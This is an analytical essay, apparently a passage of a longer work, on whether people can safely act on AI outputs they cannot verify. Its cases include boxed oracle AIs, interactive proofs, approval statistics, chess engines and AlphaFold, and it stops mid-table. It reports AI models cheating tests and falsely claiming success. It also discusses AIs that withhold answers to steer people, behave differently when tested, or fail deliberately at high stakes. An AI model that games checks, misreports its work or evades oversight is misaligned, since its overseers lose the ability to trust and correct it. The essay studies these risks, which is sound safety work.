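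Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob worries that it could affect the radio waves through the currents in its own transistors, so Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation and doesn't tell it about its hardware. Bob says it could manipulate the person reading its answers. Alice won't tell it about humans either, but Bob thinks it could infer a great deal from its own code. She limits the answers to a few bits and, when Bob points out that their timing could carry information, fixes the timing too.

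Bob asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies is better for the world. Bob objects that a hostile AI could use even that choice to steer events toward its own goals.

So Alice gives up on policies. Her last design uses Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics, to search for proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A simple program checks each proof, outputs 1 or 0, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle" might be safe but says it is useless. For any superintelligence with more complicated options than this oracle has, Yudkowsky would assume at least a one-in-three chance that people can't foresee what it might do.

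Bob's verdict depends on what he wants the oracle for. He concedes that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead with such a machine, but says this wouldn't save the world. He says the hard part at MIRI is thinking up the theorems, and that having the machine all along would have put the institute's field a week or a month ahead. When Alice suggests that the AI could also propose theorems, he answers that it would then have a rich channel for influencing how people design AI.

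Protein structure predictors show that a restricted source can be very useful. AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence. It can't recommend a policy or make an argument, yet biologists rely on its predictions. Alice's last design restricts both the subject of the answer and its length, which is a single bit. AlphaFold 2's output is far larger because its designers restricted only the subject.

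Bob could accept all this and point out that no predicted structure has prevented a dangerous AI from being built. The example shows that restricted sources can be useful, but not that they can perform a pivotal act.

### Questions with only one acceptable answer

One reply to *AGI Ruin* proposes using interactive proofs to get more than a single bit of information out of an untrusted AI. In these proofs, a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

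In a classic example, a prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, it can only guess, and it will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million, so after twenty correct answers the verifier is nearly certain that the networks differ, without knowing how the prover told them apart.

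With random questions like these, a fast verifier can in principle check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. To get a whole design, the proposal has people write a mathematical specification and ask for the shortest design that meets it, with ties broken alphabetically. They recover the design through a series of yes-or-no questions that can be checked this way, such as whether any solution starts with a certain string. Only one design is correct, so the AI can't substitute a version that serves its own aims.

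An AI can still refuse to answer. It might withhold some proofs so that people abandon one project for another that suits it better. The proposal's author considers this a potentially fatal problem. People could run several AIs and compare them, but the author doubts that this is completely safe. They could also decide in advance which question to ask after each possible response, though that might severely limit what they can achieve.

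Writing a correct specification is also difficult. People can write one for a piece of software, and perhaps for a molecular machine, since physics is mathematical. Nobody has one for ending a pandemic without doing something worse. If the specification is wrong, the procedure will still produce a design that meets it.

Researchers have since tried to adapt interactive proofs to real AI systems. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study how a limited neural network could learn to question stronger ones it can't trust. They tested their methods on a toy problem about comparing graphs and on checking computer code. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, which no committee of experts does. It also distinguishes guarantees that hold whatever the prover does from limits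 on the average error over many tasks, which give little assurance about a plan that a government will carry out once.

Many useful questions also depend on something outside the computation, such as human judgement or information on the web. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that earlier results for a single prover don't carry over directly to such questions. It offers proofs that work if the outside information has a particular mathematical structure, or if a small fraction of it could be wrong without changing the final result. A pandemic plan might not meet either condition, because one mistaken judgement about how the virus spreads could change which plan comes out best.

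## The reply that the argument concerns trust, which can be earned

A defender of the unverifiable-plan argument can also reply that the chess player is trusting her engine, since she hasn't checked the move and wouldn't claim to have.

On this reply, chess engines refute only the strong reading of the argument, which forbids acting on a plan without checking it. They confirm the weak reading, which allows this if the planner has earned trust. The chess player does well because her engine has earned her trust. A government could likewise carry out a plan it doesn't understand if it had equally good grounds for trusting the planner.

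This reply is a reconstruction, since no one appears to have published it as an answer to the charge of proving too much. Its closest basis is Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than some lesser grandmaster. He is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both, but he can predict that Kasparov will win.

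His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is confident they will arrive. That confidence requires him to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

So trusting a source means having beliefs about its aim as well as its ability. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish 17, whose moves you can't predict even though you can predict that it will beat you. The smarter an AI is, the surer you can be that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering towards. That is reassuring only if you know what the outcome is. The player knows that her engine scores moves by how likely they are to win, but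 if the ministers are wrong about what their planner is aiming for, its ability makes things worse.

Trust of this kind can reasonably override a person's own judgement. The background to a forecasting question, *Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"*, describes a hypothetical grandmaster who is confused by Stockfish's suggestion but, if asked for the best move, would still answer "whatever Stockfish said". This is only the question writer's guess, but it fits how correspondence players use their engines.

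### What approval adds

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, but hadn't got far in stating it precisely. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a simple answer if every output is either good or bad.

Suppose a share *g* of the source's outputs is good. Reviewers approve a good output with probability *s* and a bad one with probability *f*. Then

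*P*(good given approval) = *gs* / (*gs* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are good and win approval. The denominator adds the share that are bad but win approval.

If a source with *g* = 0.99 produces 10,000 plans, 9,900 are good and 100 are bad. When *s* and *f* are both 0.95, the reviewers approve 9,405 of the good plans and 95 of the bad ones, so 99% of the approved plans are good, the same share as before the review. Of the 500 plans they reject, 495 are good, although rejecting that many may look like diligence.

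If the reviewers are much better at spotting bad plans, and *f* is 0.10, they approve only 10 bad plans. The share of good plans among those they approve rises to about 0.999. Roughly one approved plan in 940 is bad, instead of one in 100.

Approval multiplies the odds that a plan is good by the ratio of *s* to *f*, which is 9.5 in the second case and 1 in the first. The weak reading describes the case where the ratio is 1. Real reviewers will often achieve a somewhat higher ratio, and much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about how much higher.

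Whether an AI can earn trust in its plans probably depends on the subject. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that human evaluation has a better track record in fields like biology, physics and computer science than in philosophy or futurism. A pandemic plan would include both virology and forecasts of how the public will behave over several years. Its reviewers might catch most of the mistakes in the virology but few in the forecasts.

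Even good reviewers will approve mostly bad plans if the source is bad enough. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 plans are good. Reviewers who approve 95% of good plans (*s* = 0.95) and 10% of bad ones (*f* = 0.10) will approve 95 good plans and 990 bad ones, so about 91% of the plans they approve are bad. Someone who expects nearly every plan for a superhumanly ambitious goal to be lethal should therefore worry about the source even if the reviewers are excellent.

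Approval can also count against a plan, if reviewers are more likely to approve bad plans than good ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one way *f* could rise. The paper considers AI systems that research how to make later AI systems safe. Training these systems on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, so the errors that remain are mostly ones reviewers are unlikely to catch. Some will also be unlike any mistake a person would make. For example, a research agent might name a test for hidden scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

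Good plans may also look strange, which would lower *s*. If *s* fell to 0.5 and *f* were 0.9, only about 98% of the approved plans from a source with *g* = 0.99 would be good, compared with 99% of all its plans. The ministers would be better off picking a plan without reading any. Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that things are this bad, and nobody knows the values of *s* and *f* for superhuman plans.

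### What a track record is worth

If approval adds little, the case for acting depends on *g*, and the most direct evidence about *g* is the source's past results. Reliabilist philosophers of science defend opaque simulations with such evidence, but it has a numerical limit.

Suppose the source has completed *n* tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If the failure rate were any higher, the source would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once. So if 300 parachutes from a factory all open, you can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred will fail.

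This is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. They conclude that the risk is probably below 3/*n*, not that it is zero.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about one in a thousand. If one failure causes a loss of *L*, the expected loss from the next use after *n* trials without a failure is at most about 3*L*/*n*, with the same confidence.

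For the chess player, *L* is one lost game. If her engine has played 3,000 games without losing, she should expect to lose no more than about one game in a thousand. The engine's record doesn't have to be perfect, since an engine that loses occasionally may still be the best adviser she can get.

If the source is a planner and one failure would kill ten million people, the same record allows an expected loss of up to 10,000 lives per plan. To lower the bound to one in a million, the government would need three million successful trials. At one plan a week, that would take more than 57,000 years.

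The bound is an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be much lower. A government might also reasonably accept a risk of one in a thousand if doing nothing would be worse, for example if the pandemic were certain to kill fifty million people. But if the possible loss is the death of everyone, even a very long record of success leaves a large expected loss.

### What has to be true of the trials

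The calculation treats the next task as if it came from the same pool as the earlier ones. That is nearly true of chess games, but much less true when a planner moves from tasks where people can tolerate failure to one where they can't.

Harder tasks can bring out failures that easier ones don't. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but someone who had only seen these models do easy work would have had little reason to expect such high rates.

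In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares studying today's systems to prepare for human-like ones to studying human medicine "by experimenting only on lab mice". He adds that preparing for systems far beyond human ability would be a further leap, more like planning for first contact with extraterrestrials. Point 12 of *AGI Ruin*, in MIRI's edition, similarly warns that problems that appear in a highly intelligent system may never show up at lower, safer levels of intelligence.

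Testing a plan one piece at a time doesn't always help. *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species* describes a chess player who may ask an AI for the best move once per game. At the critical moment she plays the baffling move it suggests, and the resulting position is so intricate that she doesn't know how to go on. The move may have been the best one only for a player who could continue as well as the AI. The correspondence player avoids this problem because she can consult her engine on every move. A government that carried out the first hundred steps of a plan and then improvised might fail even if the whole plan would have worked. It might also succeed with those hundred steps and learn little about the thousands that follow.

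The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 groups of 100 nearly identical tasks, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which would raise the bound to about 10%. Agreement between AI systems has the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research agents often share weights (the numbers a network learns in training), training methods and data, so a thousand of them can make the same mistake.

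People also have to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked in any trial that found no harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents took part and answered truthfully, burglary is probably rare there. If only one failure in ten comes to light, 3,000 trials with no known failures put the upper bound on the true failure rate at one in a hundred, not one in a thousand.

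Finally, the source has to behave the same way when the stakes are high. A chess engine scores a position by the same method in a friendly game and in a championship. A planner that could tell minor tasks from important ones might do well on every minor task and deliberately fail the one that mattered. Some AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test. In point 14, Yudkowsky argues that an AI might first seriously consider killing and replacing its programmers when it becomes powerful enough to succeed. If so, its earlier record can't show how it would choose.

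### Visible results, many trials and bounded loss

The calculation and its assumptions point to three features that can make it reasonable to rely on an output nobody can check:

- Users can see when the source has failed.
- The source has done many comparable tasks.
- Users can put a limit on the loss from a failure, and can bear it.

A narrow domain such as chess makes all three conditions easier to meet, but it isn't necessary. Lithium treatment meets them even though nobody knows all the rules of the human body. The reply about trust therefore explains a case that the reply about narrow domains leaves out.

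A short record can be enough when little is at stake. If a player is willing to risk losing a tenth of a game on average, 30 games without a loss are enough. Being able to see the results is harder to replace, since nobody can count successes without knowing which trials succeeded.

It also matters how quickly failures become visible. Christiano explains why in *Low stakes alignment*, where he describes a setting in which people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions. What matters is its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the delay before the AI can learn from a decision, counted in decisions, and *T* the total number of decisions. His goal is for the AI's total shortfall, compared with an AI that does what people want, to grow no faster than

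ρ*k*√*T*

If *T* grows a hundredfold, this total grows only tenfold, so the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth of what it was. For one simple class of problems, a standard training method provably meets this kind of bound. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but doesn't prove it.

Limiting the loss from each plan is not enough when harm appears late, because losses can accumulate before anyone adds them up. If a government adopts one plan a week and the harm from each takes ten years to appear, it will have adopted about 520 plans before it sees harm from the first. The loss from each might have been tolerable on its own. Christiano also warns that a world of low-stakes decisions can still go badly wrong if people don't understand what AI systems are doing, because it can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces".

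Some failures also remove the chance to try again. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano compares AI systems to employees. An employer can survive an employee who embezzles a little money. But if people have handed most work to AI systems that are collectively much more powerful than they are, a failure might take away "the machinery by which you could have chosen to delegate to someone else".

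### How much the reply concedes

The objector can answer that this reply gives up the main point. The unverifiable-plan argument was supposed to show that something is wrong with approving a plan nobody can check. But people can act safely on unverifiable outputs when the results are visible, there are many trials and losses are limited, so unverifiability alone is not a reason to reject a plan. The pandemic plan looks reckless because nobody has tried anything like it and a failure could be enormous. Both would also be true if human experts had written the plan in plain language.

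The defender can accept most of this. Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the real lethality to the first critical try, and he uses points 28 to 30 only to argue that careful reading can't make up for the missing trials.

The approval formula shows why that matters. Suppose the government thinks a plan from a new source is as likely to be bad as good, so *g* is 0.5. Reviewers with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10 would raise the probability that an approved plan is good to about 0.90. With *f* = 0.95, it would stay at 0.5. When the source has an excellent record, the same improvement in review raises the probability only from 0.99 to 0.999. Being unable to check a plan therefore matters much more when its source has no track record. The chess player loses very little by not understanding her engine, but the ministers may lose the only protection they had. Human authorship would also make a difference,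 because experts who had written the plan could explain it, and other experts would have a better chance of catching their mistakes.

This answer saves the argument from proving too much, but it also leaves open that a planner could earn enough trust in some other way. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes starting with AIs that are no more capable than top human experts and having them help make their successors trustworthy. People could hand over some tasks before others. The essay says that doing this in a rush would be hugely risky, and it mostly assumes that the first AIs aren't scheming and don't behave differently when tested.

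Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such a chain would hold even if none of the AIs were scheming. Each generation would help produce the evidence that the next one is safe, and a mistake in that evidence could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before they noticed it. They contrast this with physics, where scientists believed for decades, without serious harm, that light travelled through an invisible aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon the idea.

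## Superhuman chess moves

The correspondence player can't see why her engine recommends giving up a rook. How far she could check the move depends on how the engine found it and how many pieces are left on the board.

### How an engine chooses

Chess engines still follow a scheme the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1950. They look ahead through possible continuations, score each resulting position, and pick the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent also plays as well as possible. Stockfish 18, the strongest engine when Press and Golubev (2026) wrote *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, scores millions of positions per second with a neural network.

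Suppose the player can either retreat her rook or sacrifice it, and her opponent has two replies to each move. If she retreats, the engine scores the two resulting positions at +0.4 and +0.6, measured in pawns, with positive scores favoring her. If she sacrifices, it scores them at +3.0 and +1.1. The opponent will choose whichever reply is worse for her, so the retreat scores +0.4 and the sacrifice +1.1. The engine therefore recommends the sacrifice, although she immediately loses a rook, which is worth about five pawns.

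A real search goes much deeper, and no engine examines everything. An engine can safely skip the remaining replies to a move once it finds one that makes the move worse than an alternative. But engines also neglect moves that only look unpromising, and so can miss good ones. In *Chess AI* (2021), researchers gave the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero a puzzle with a forced checkmate. After searching 60 million positions, Leela still ranked the winning first move fourth and gave it a 4.9% chance of winning. It found the checkmate only when the researchers supplied that first move. Stockfish found it unaided after searching about 500 million positions.

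The player can confirm that a move is legal and play through the line the engine expects. If the line is a short forced checkmate, she can try every reply herself, so it works as a certificate. But the line usually ends in a score such as +1.1, which she cannot recompute.

There may be no short proof for her to ask for. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) note in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that evaluating game trees in general is believed to lie outside NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates a computer can check quickly. This claim concerns games of any size and doesn't rule out a short proof for a particular chess position.

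An explanation in words is easier to get but hard to rely on. Press and Golubev asked eight language models to name features that separate the positions following an engine's best move from those following a weaker one. A good feature should also be present in new positions where the advantage remains and absent from very similar positions where a later mistake has lost it. The models' average scores ranged from 3% to 17%, where 100% is perfect. One explanation amounted to saying that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. It fitted every example the model had seen, but also every similar position where the advantage was gone.

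Press and Golubev's own method, which tests candidate features on 200,000 positions, raised the averages to between 17% and 30%. Fifteen titled players preferred its explanations in 60% of 232 comparisons, though the margin of error includes an even split. When two of them judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time. So even a strong player's judgment that an explanation is convincing is fairly weak evidence that it is right. Press and Golubev also do not claim that their explanations reproduce the engine's reasoning.

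### Moves with a proof behind them

Near the end of a game, the player may have an endgame tablebase, which is much better than an evaluation. Existing tablebases are databases that give the result of best play by both sides for every position with up to seven pieces, counting both kings.

Programmers build a tablebase backwards:

1. They list every position in which the side to move is checkmated, and mark it lost.
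2. They mark a position won if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. They mark a position lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new position qualifies. Everything left over is a draw.

If the database also records how many moves each win takes, a simple program can check every entry against the entries for positions one move away. The player may find a tablebase move as baffling as the rook sacrifice, but she doesn't have to trust the skill of whatever produced it.

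*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) draws the same contrast: tablebases play perfectly in the positions they cover, while engines handle any position but mostly without an absolute guarantee. In practice, people often ignore the difference. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) says researchers can treat an engine's evaluations as an oracle if the search is long enough. This convention is sensible, but it rests on the engine's past results. The rook sacrifice comes from a position with far more than seven pieces, too many for a tablebase, so its only support is the engine's record.

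### Why a match shows more than a move

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than her opponent's, her expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For *d* = 400, the power of ten is 0.1, so *E* is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. She should score about 91 points in 100 games. Even a short match can reveal a gap that large. If two engines were equally strong and never drew, a given one of them would win nine or more games out of ten only about 1% of the time.

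A single move reveals much less. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a rating of 1500, a little above beginner level. White could sometimes borrow a move from Stockfish at its full strength of 3190. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 would score about one point in 17,000 games against an opponent that strong. Yet borrowing one move at a random moment left White's average score at 0.512, compared with about 0.51 without help, and borrowing five raised it only to 0.585.

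The timing mattered a lot. When the strong engine chose when to intervene, one move raised the average to 0.705 and two raised it to 0.822. Much of the strong engine's advantage therefore comes from a few critical positions. Comparing the two engines' recommendations in one random position would probably reveal little about which was better, and a weak player wouldn't know which positions were critical.

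A match tests an engine over thousands of moves without anyone having to judge them individually. The rules determine who won, and a novice can recognise checkmate. But the result is evidence about the engine as a whole. If a player wins after sacrificing a rook, the sacrifice may still have been a mistake that her opponent failed to punish.

### Errors an amateur can see

People can find some of an engine's mistakes without being able to judge its moves. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for evaluations that contradict each other. They used four rules:

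- If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should hardly change it either.
- Swapping the two sides' positions, along with whose turn it is, should make no difference.
- If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference.

They tested Leela on 400,000 positions from a database of games for the first three rules, and on 200,000 artificial positions for the last. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Playing its recommended move changed the evaluation by more than 0.5, half the distance between a draw and a win, in 0.03% of cases. Rotating or reflecting the board changed it that much in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move that allowed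 checkmate. After the move, its estimate fell to zero.

Stockfish also failed some of the tests. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced its failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

When two evaluations contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but a consistency check doesn't show which. An engine that passes may still have flaws, as Fluri and colleagues warn. These checks can therefore give people reason to distrust a source, but little reason to approve a particular output.

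A low error rate is tolerable in chess because games are short. If an engine seriously misjudged 0.03% of positions, independently of one another, a forty-move game would contain such an error about 1% of the time. A plan of 3,000 steps with the same error rate per step would contain at least one about 59% of the time. Nobody knows the real rate for plans, but a source that is right at nearly every step can still produce long plans that usually contain a serious mistake.

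### What grandmasters can learn

The strongest human players might be able to narrow the gap. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero uses and people apparently don't.

The researchers first compared the lines AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, looking for patterns in its network's internal activity that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve, and if it matched AlphaZero's games better than it matched human games. Then they gave four grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions and tested them on new puzzles. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four as Vladimir Kramnik,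 Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved the bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called it clever. This supports Mowshowitz's point that people can often understand a course of action once someone proposes it.

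The study doesn't show that the grandmasters could have reliably approved AlphaZero's moves. A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters would reject a bad move presented with an equally impressive line. The results suggest that *s* in the approval formula can rise, but the study didn't measure *f*. The sample was also tiny, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the new puzzles.

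### When a weaker player has to continue

An engine's excellent move can be a bad one for a person to play. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it rates moves as if both sides will keep playing extremely well. Schut and colleagues observe that people often choose a slightly worse move if it makes them less likely to make a mistake later.

Hamade and colleagues measured what happens when a strong engine ignores this. In their main experiment, each team had a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which would play it. The weak one was Maia, a network trained to imitate players rated about 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. One team's strong program was Leela, and the other's was one of three programs designed to allow for a weak partner.

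All three designs beat Leela's team. The most successful one looked two moves ahead, one by each side, and considered every combination of strong and weak players who might make them. Its team scored about 66%, even though the program lost most of its ordinary games against Leela. Its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, lowering its team's winning probability by an average of 1.37 percentage points compared with 1.16. But its partner's moves lowered that probability by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

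Some of this came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, rather than from helping the partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a version of Stockfish weakened to the same strength, programs that had trained with Maia lost. They had adapted to Maia's style of play as well as its skill level.

The partners in these experiments were programs, but Keren's data suggest that people have a similar problem. He looked at positions around move 30 in which White's expected score was 0.75. Stockfish set to a rating of 1500 averaged 0.81 from such positions, while people rated about the same averaged 0.64.

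When people must carry out a plan, the best plan on paper may therefore be the wrong one to choose. Suppose plan A has a 95% chance of stopping a pandemic if officials carry out every step perfectly, but only a 50% chance if they make their usual mistakes. Plan B has an 85% chance with perfect execution and an 80% chance with the usual mistakes. A planner that compares the plans assuming perfect execution will choose A, but officials who make their usual mistakes would do much better with B. People can't detect this problem from the planner's track record if the planner carried out those tasks itself.

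Under this remedy, the planner needs an accurate model of the mistakes officials make in order to choose B. That model would make it better able to help officials, but also to mislead them. Hamade and colleagues' programs used their models of weak players both to help partners and to trap opponents.

### Why the player is safe

The correspondence player mostly avoids the partner problem because she can keep consulting her engine. She still can't check the rook sacrifice by inspection, but the chess case has all six features that can make an output safer to use without such a check.

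Three of them are about the engine and the game: the engine's scores don't depend on her reaction, she knows the rules, and each move carries little information.

The other three matter most, and they concern trial and error. She sees the result of every game. Engines can play an enormous number of comparable games, and Keren averaged each of his scores over a million. If the engine is wrong, the worst that happens is that she loses. The contradictions that Fluri and colleagues found don't give her a reason to stop using her engine, though they would be alarming in a system whose every error was a disaster. It would be different if someone were exploiting such weaknesses on purpose, as researchers have done with Go programs, or if her adviser were lying to her.

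The stakes are low because of how she uses the engine, not the engine itself. If she had bet her house on the game, she should still follow its advice, because she is unlikely to find a better move on her own. But its record of winning wouldn't make the bet sensible.

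## Predicted protein structures

A biologist who relies on a predicted protein structure may never find out how useful it was, whereas the chess player finds out at the end of the game how much her engine helped. Also, nobody knows all the rules that govern how proteins behave in a cell.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its shape creates a pocket for an iron-containing molecule, and the pocket lets the iron pick up and release oxygen.

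### What AlphaFold returns

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 starts from the order of the amino acids in a protein chain and from similar chains in other organisms. The similar chains help because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. A neural network turns this information into coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). Training scored the network's predictions against structures measured in laboratories, so how a reader would react to a prediction played no part in the score.

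The program also gives each amino acid in the chain, or residue, a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted distances from that residue to nearby ones match the real distances. Biologists treat a score above 90 as very high confidence and one below 70 as low.

A second output, the predicted aligned error, estimates for each pair of residues how far out of place one would be if you lined up the predicted and real structures at the other. Suppose a protein has two rigid parts with a loose hinge between them. Every residue in both parts may score above 90 while the predicted aligned error between the parts is large. A biologist can then rely on the shape of each part but not on the angle between them.

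Many proteins also have stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws these as loose, low-scoring ribbons, which experienced users ignore. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, builds a structure by refining random starting positions, and it can make a shapeless stretch look like a real fold. Its developers reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions to the training data. The false folds usually still get low scores, but someone who looks only at the picture may not realize they are false.

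### Why nobody can confirm a fold by looking at it

A reader can check that a predicted structure's bonds have plausible lengths and angles and that no two atoms overlap. But these checks only test consistency, and AlphaFold 2 can adjust the atoms in a final step to remove impossible geometry. Jumper and colleagues found that this step makes the structures look better but doesn't make them more accurate.

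In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared predictions with laboratory data. Only 0.2% of side chains (the part of each amino acid that sticks out from the chain) had unusual shapes in the predictions, compared with 1.5% in the published laboratory models. Yet where the two disagreed, the laboratory models fitted the data much better, so a reviewer who judged structures by their geometry would often have preferred the wrong one.

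To confirm a fold from the predicted structure alone, a reader would have to show that the protein chain settles into that shape rather than another. Simulating the folding is too slow even for moderately large proteins, and the available physical models aren't accurate enough. The prediction also doesn't come with a proof that the reader could check instead.

Laboratories can check a predicted structure by measuring the protein itself. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, record how it scatters X-rays, and calculate where the electrons are. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the protein, image them with an electron microscope, and combine the images. Nuclear magnetic resonance reveals which atoms lie close together. None of these methods requires anyone to understand AlphaFold, but solving one structure can take months or years.

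### Blind trials

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) describes how laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to solve, and the organisers release only the sequences. Teams submit predictions before the structures are public. Independent assessors, who can't compete in the part they judge, then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

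AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 with a median error along the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

By 2024, predicting the fold of a single protein had become nearly routine. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* counts 101 targets and more than 128,000 submissions in that year's CASP round, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the teams missed no single-protein fold. Predictors still had trouble with irregular regions and with proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain.

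CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau in the 2024 results, so they focused the 2026 round on weaker areas. They said predicting the structures of antibodies bound to their targets was a major area of failure for current methods. Predictions of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins were also often less accurate than experiments.

The 2026 results came out at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins and for immune complexes, among other tasks. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the candidate that scores best on a quality assessment. The supercomputer centre itself supplied the information, which included no accuracy figures. First place shows only that the team beat its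 rivals, so even the best predictions of immune complexes could still be too inaccurate to use.

CASP provides much better evidence than a reader's impression of a structure, but the record has limits. By the rule of three, even a hundred correct folds in a row would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%. Many of the competing methods are built around AlphaFold 2, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. CASP can also only test predictions for proteins whose structures some laboratory manages to solve, so nobody can measure accuracy on the proteins that no laboratory method can solve, where predictions would be most valuable.

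### How often confident predictions are wrong

Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's predictions and laboratories' published models with experimental data at the level of individual atoms. For 102 crystal structures, they calculated electron density maps from the original X-ray data without using the published models. The published models had an average correlation of 0.86 with these maps, and AlphaFold 2's predictions averaged 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match.

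They also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the published model:

| Confidence score (pLDDT) | Median error | More than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
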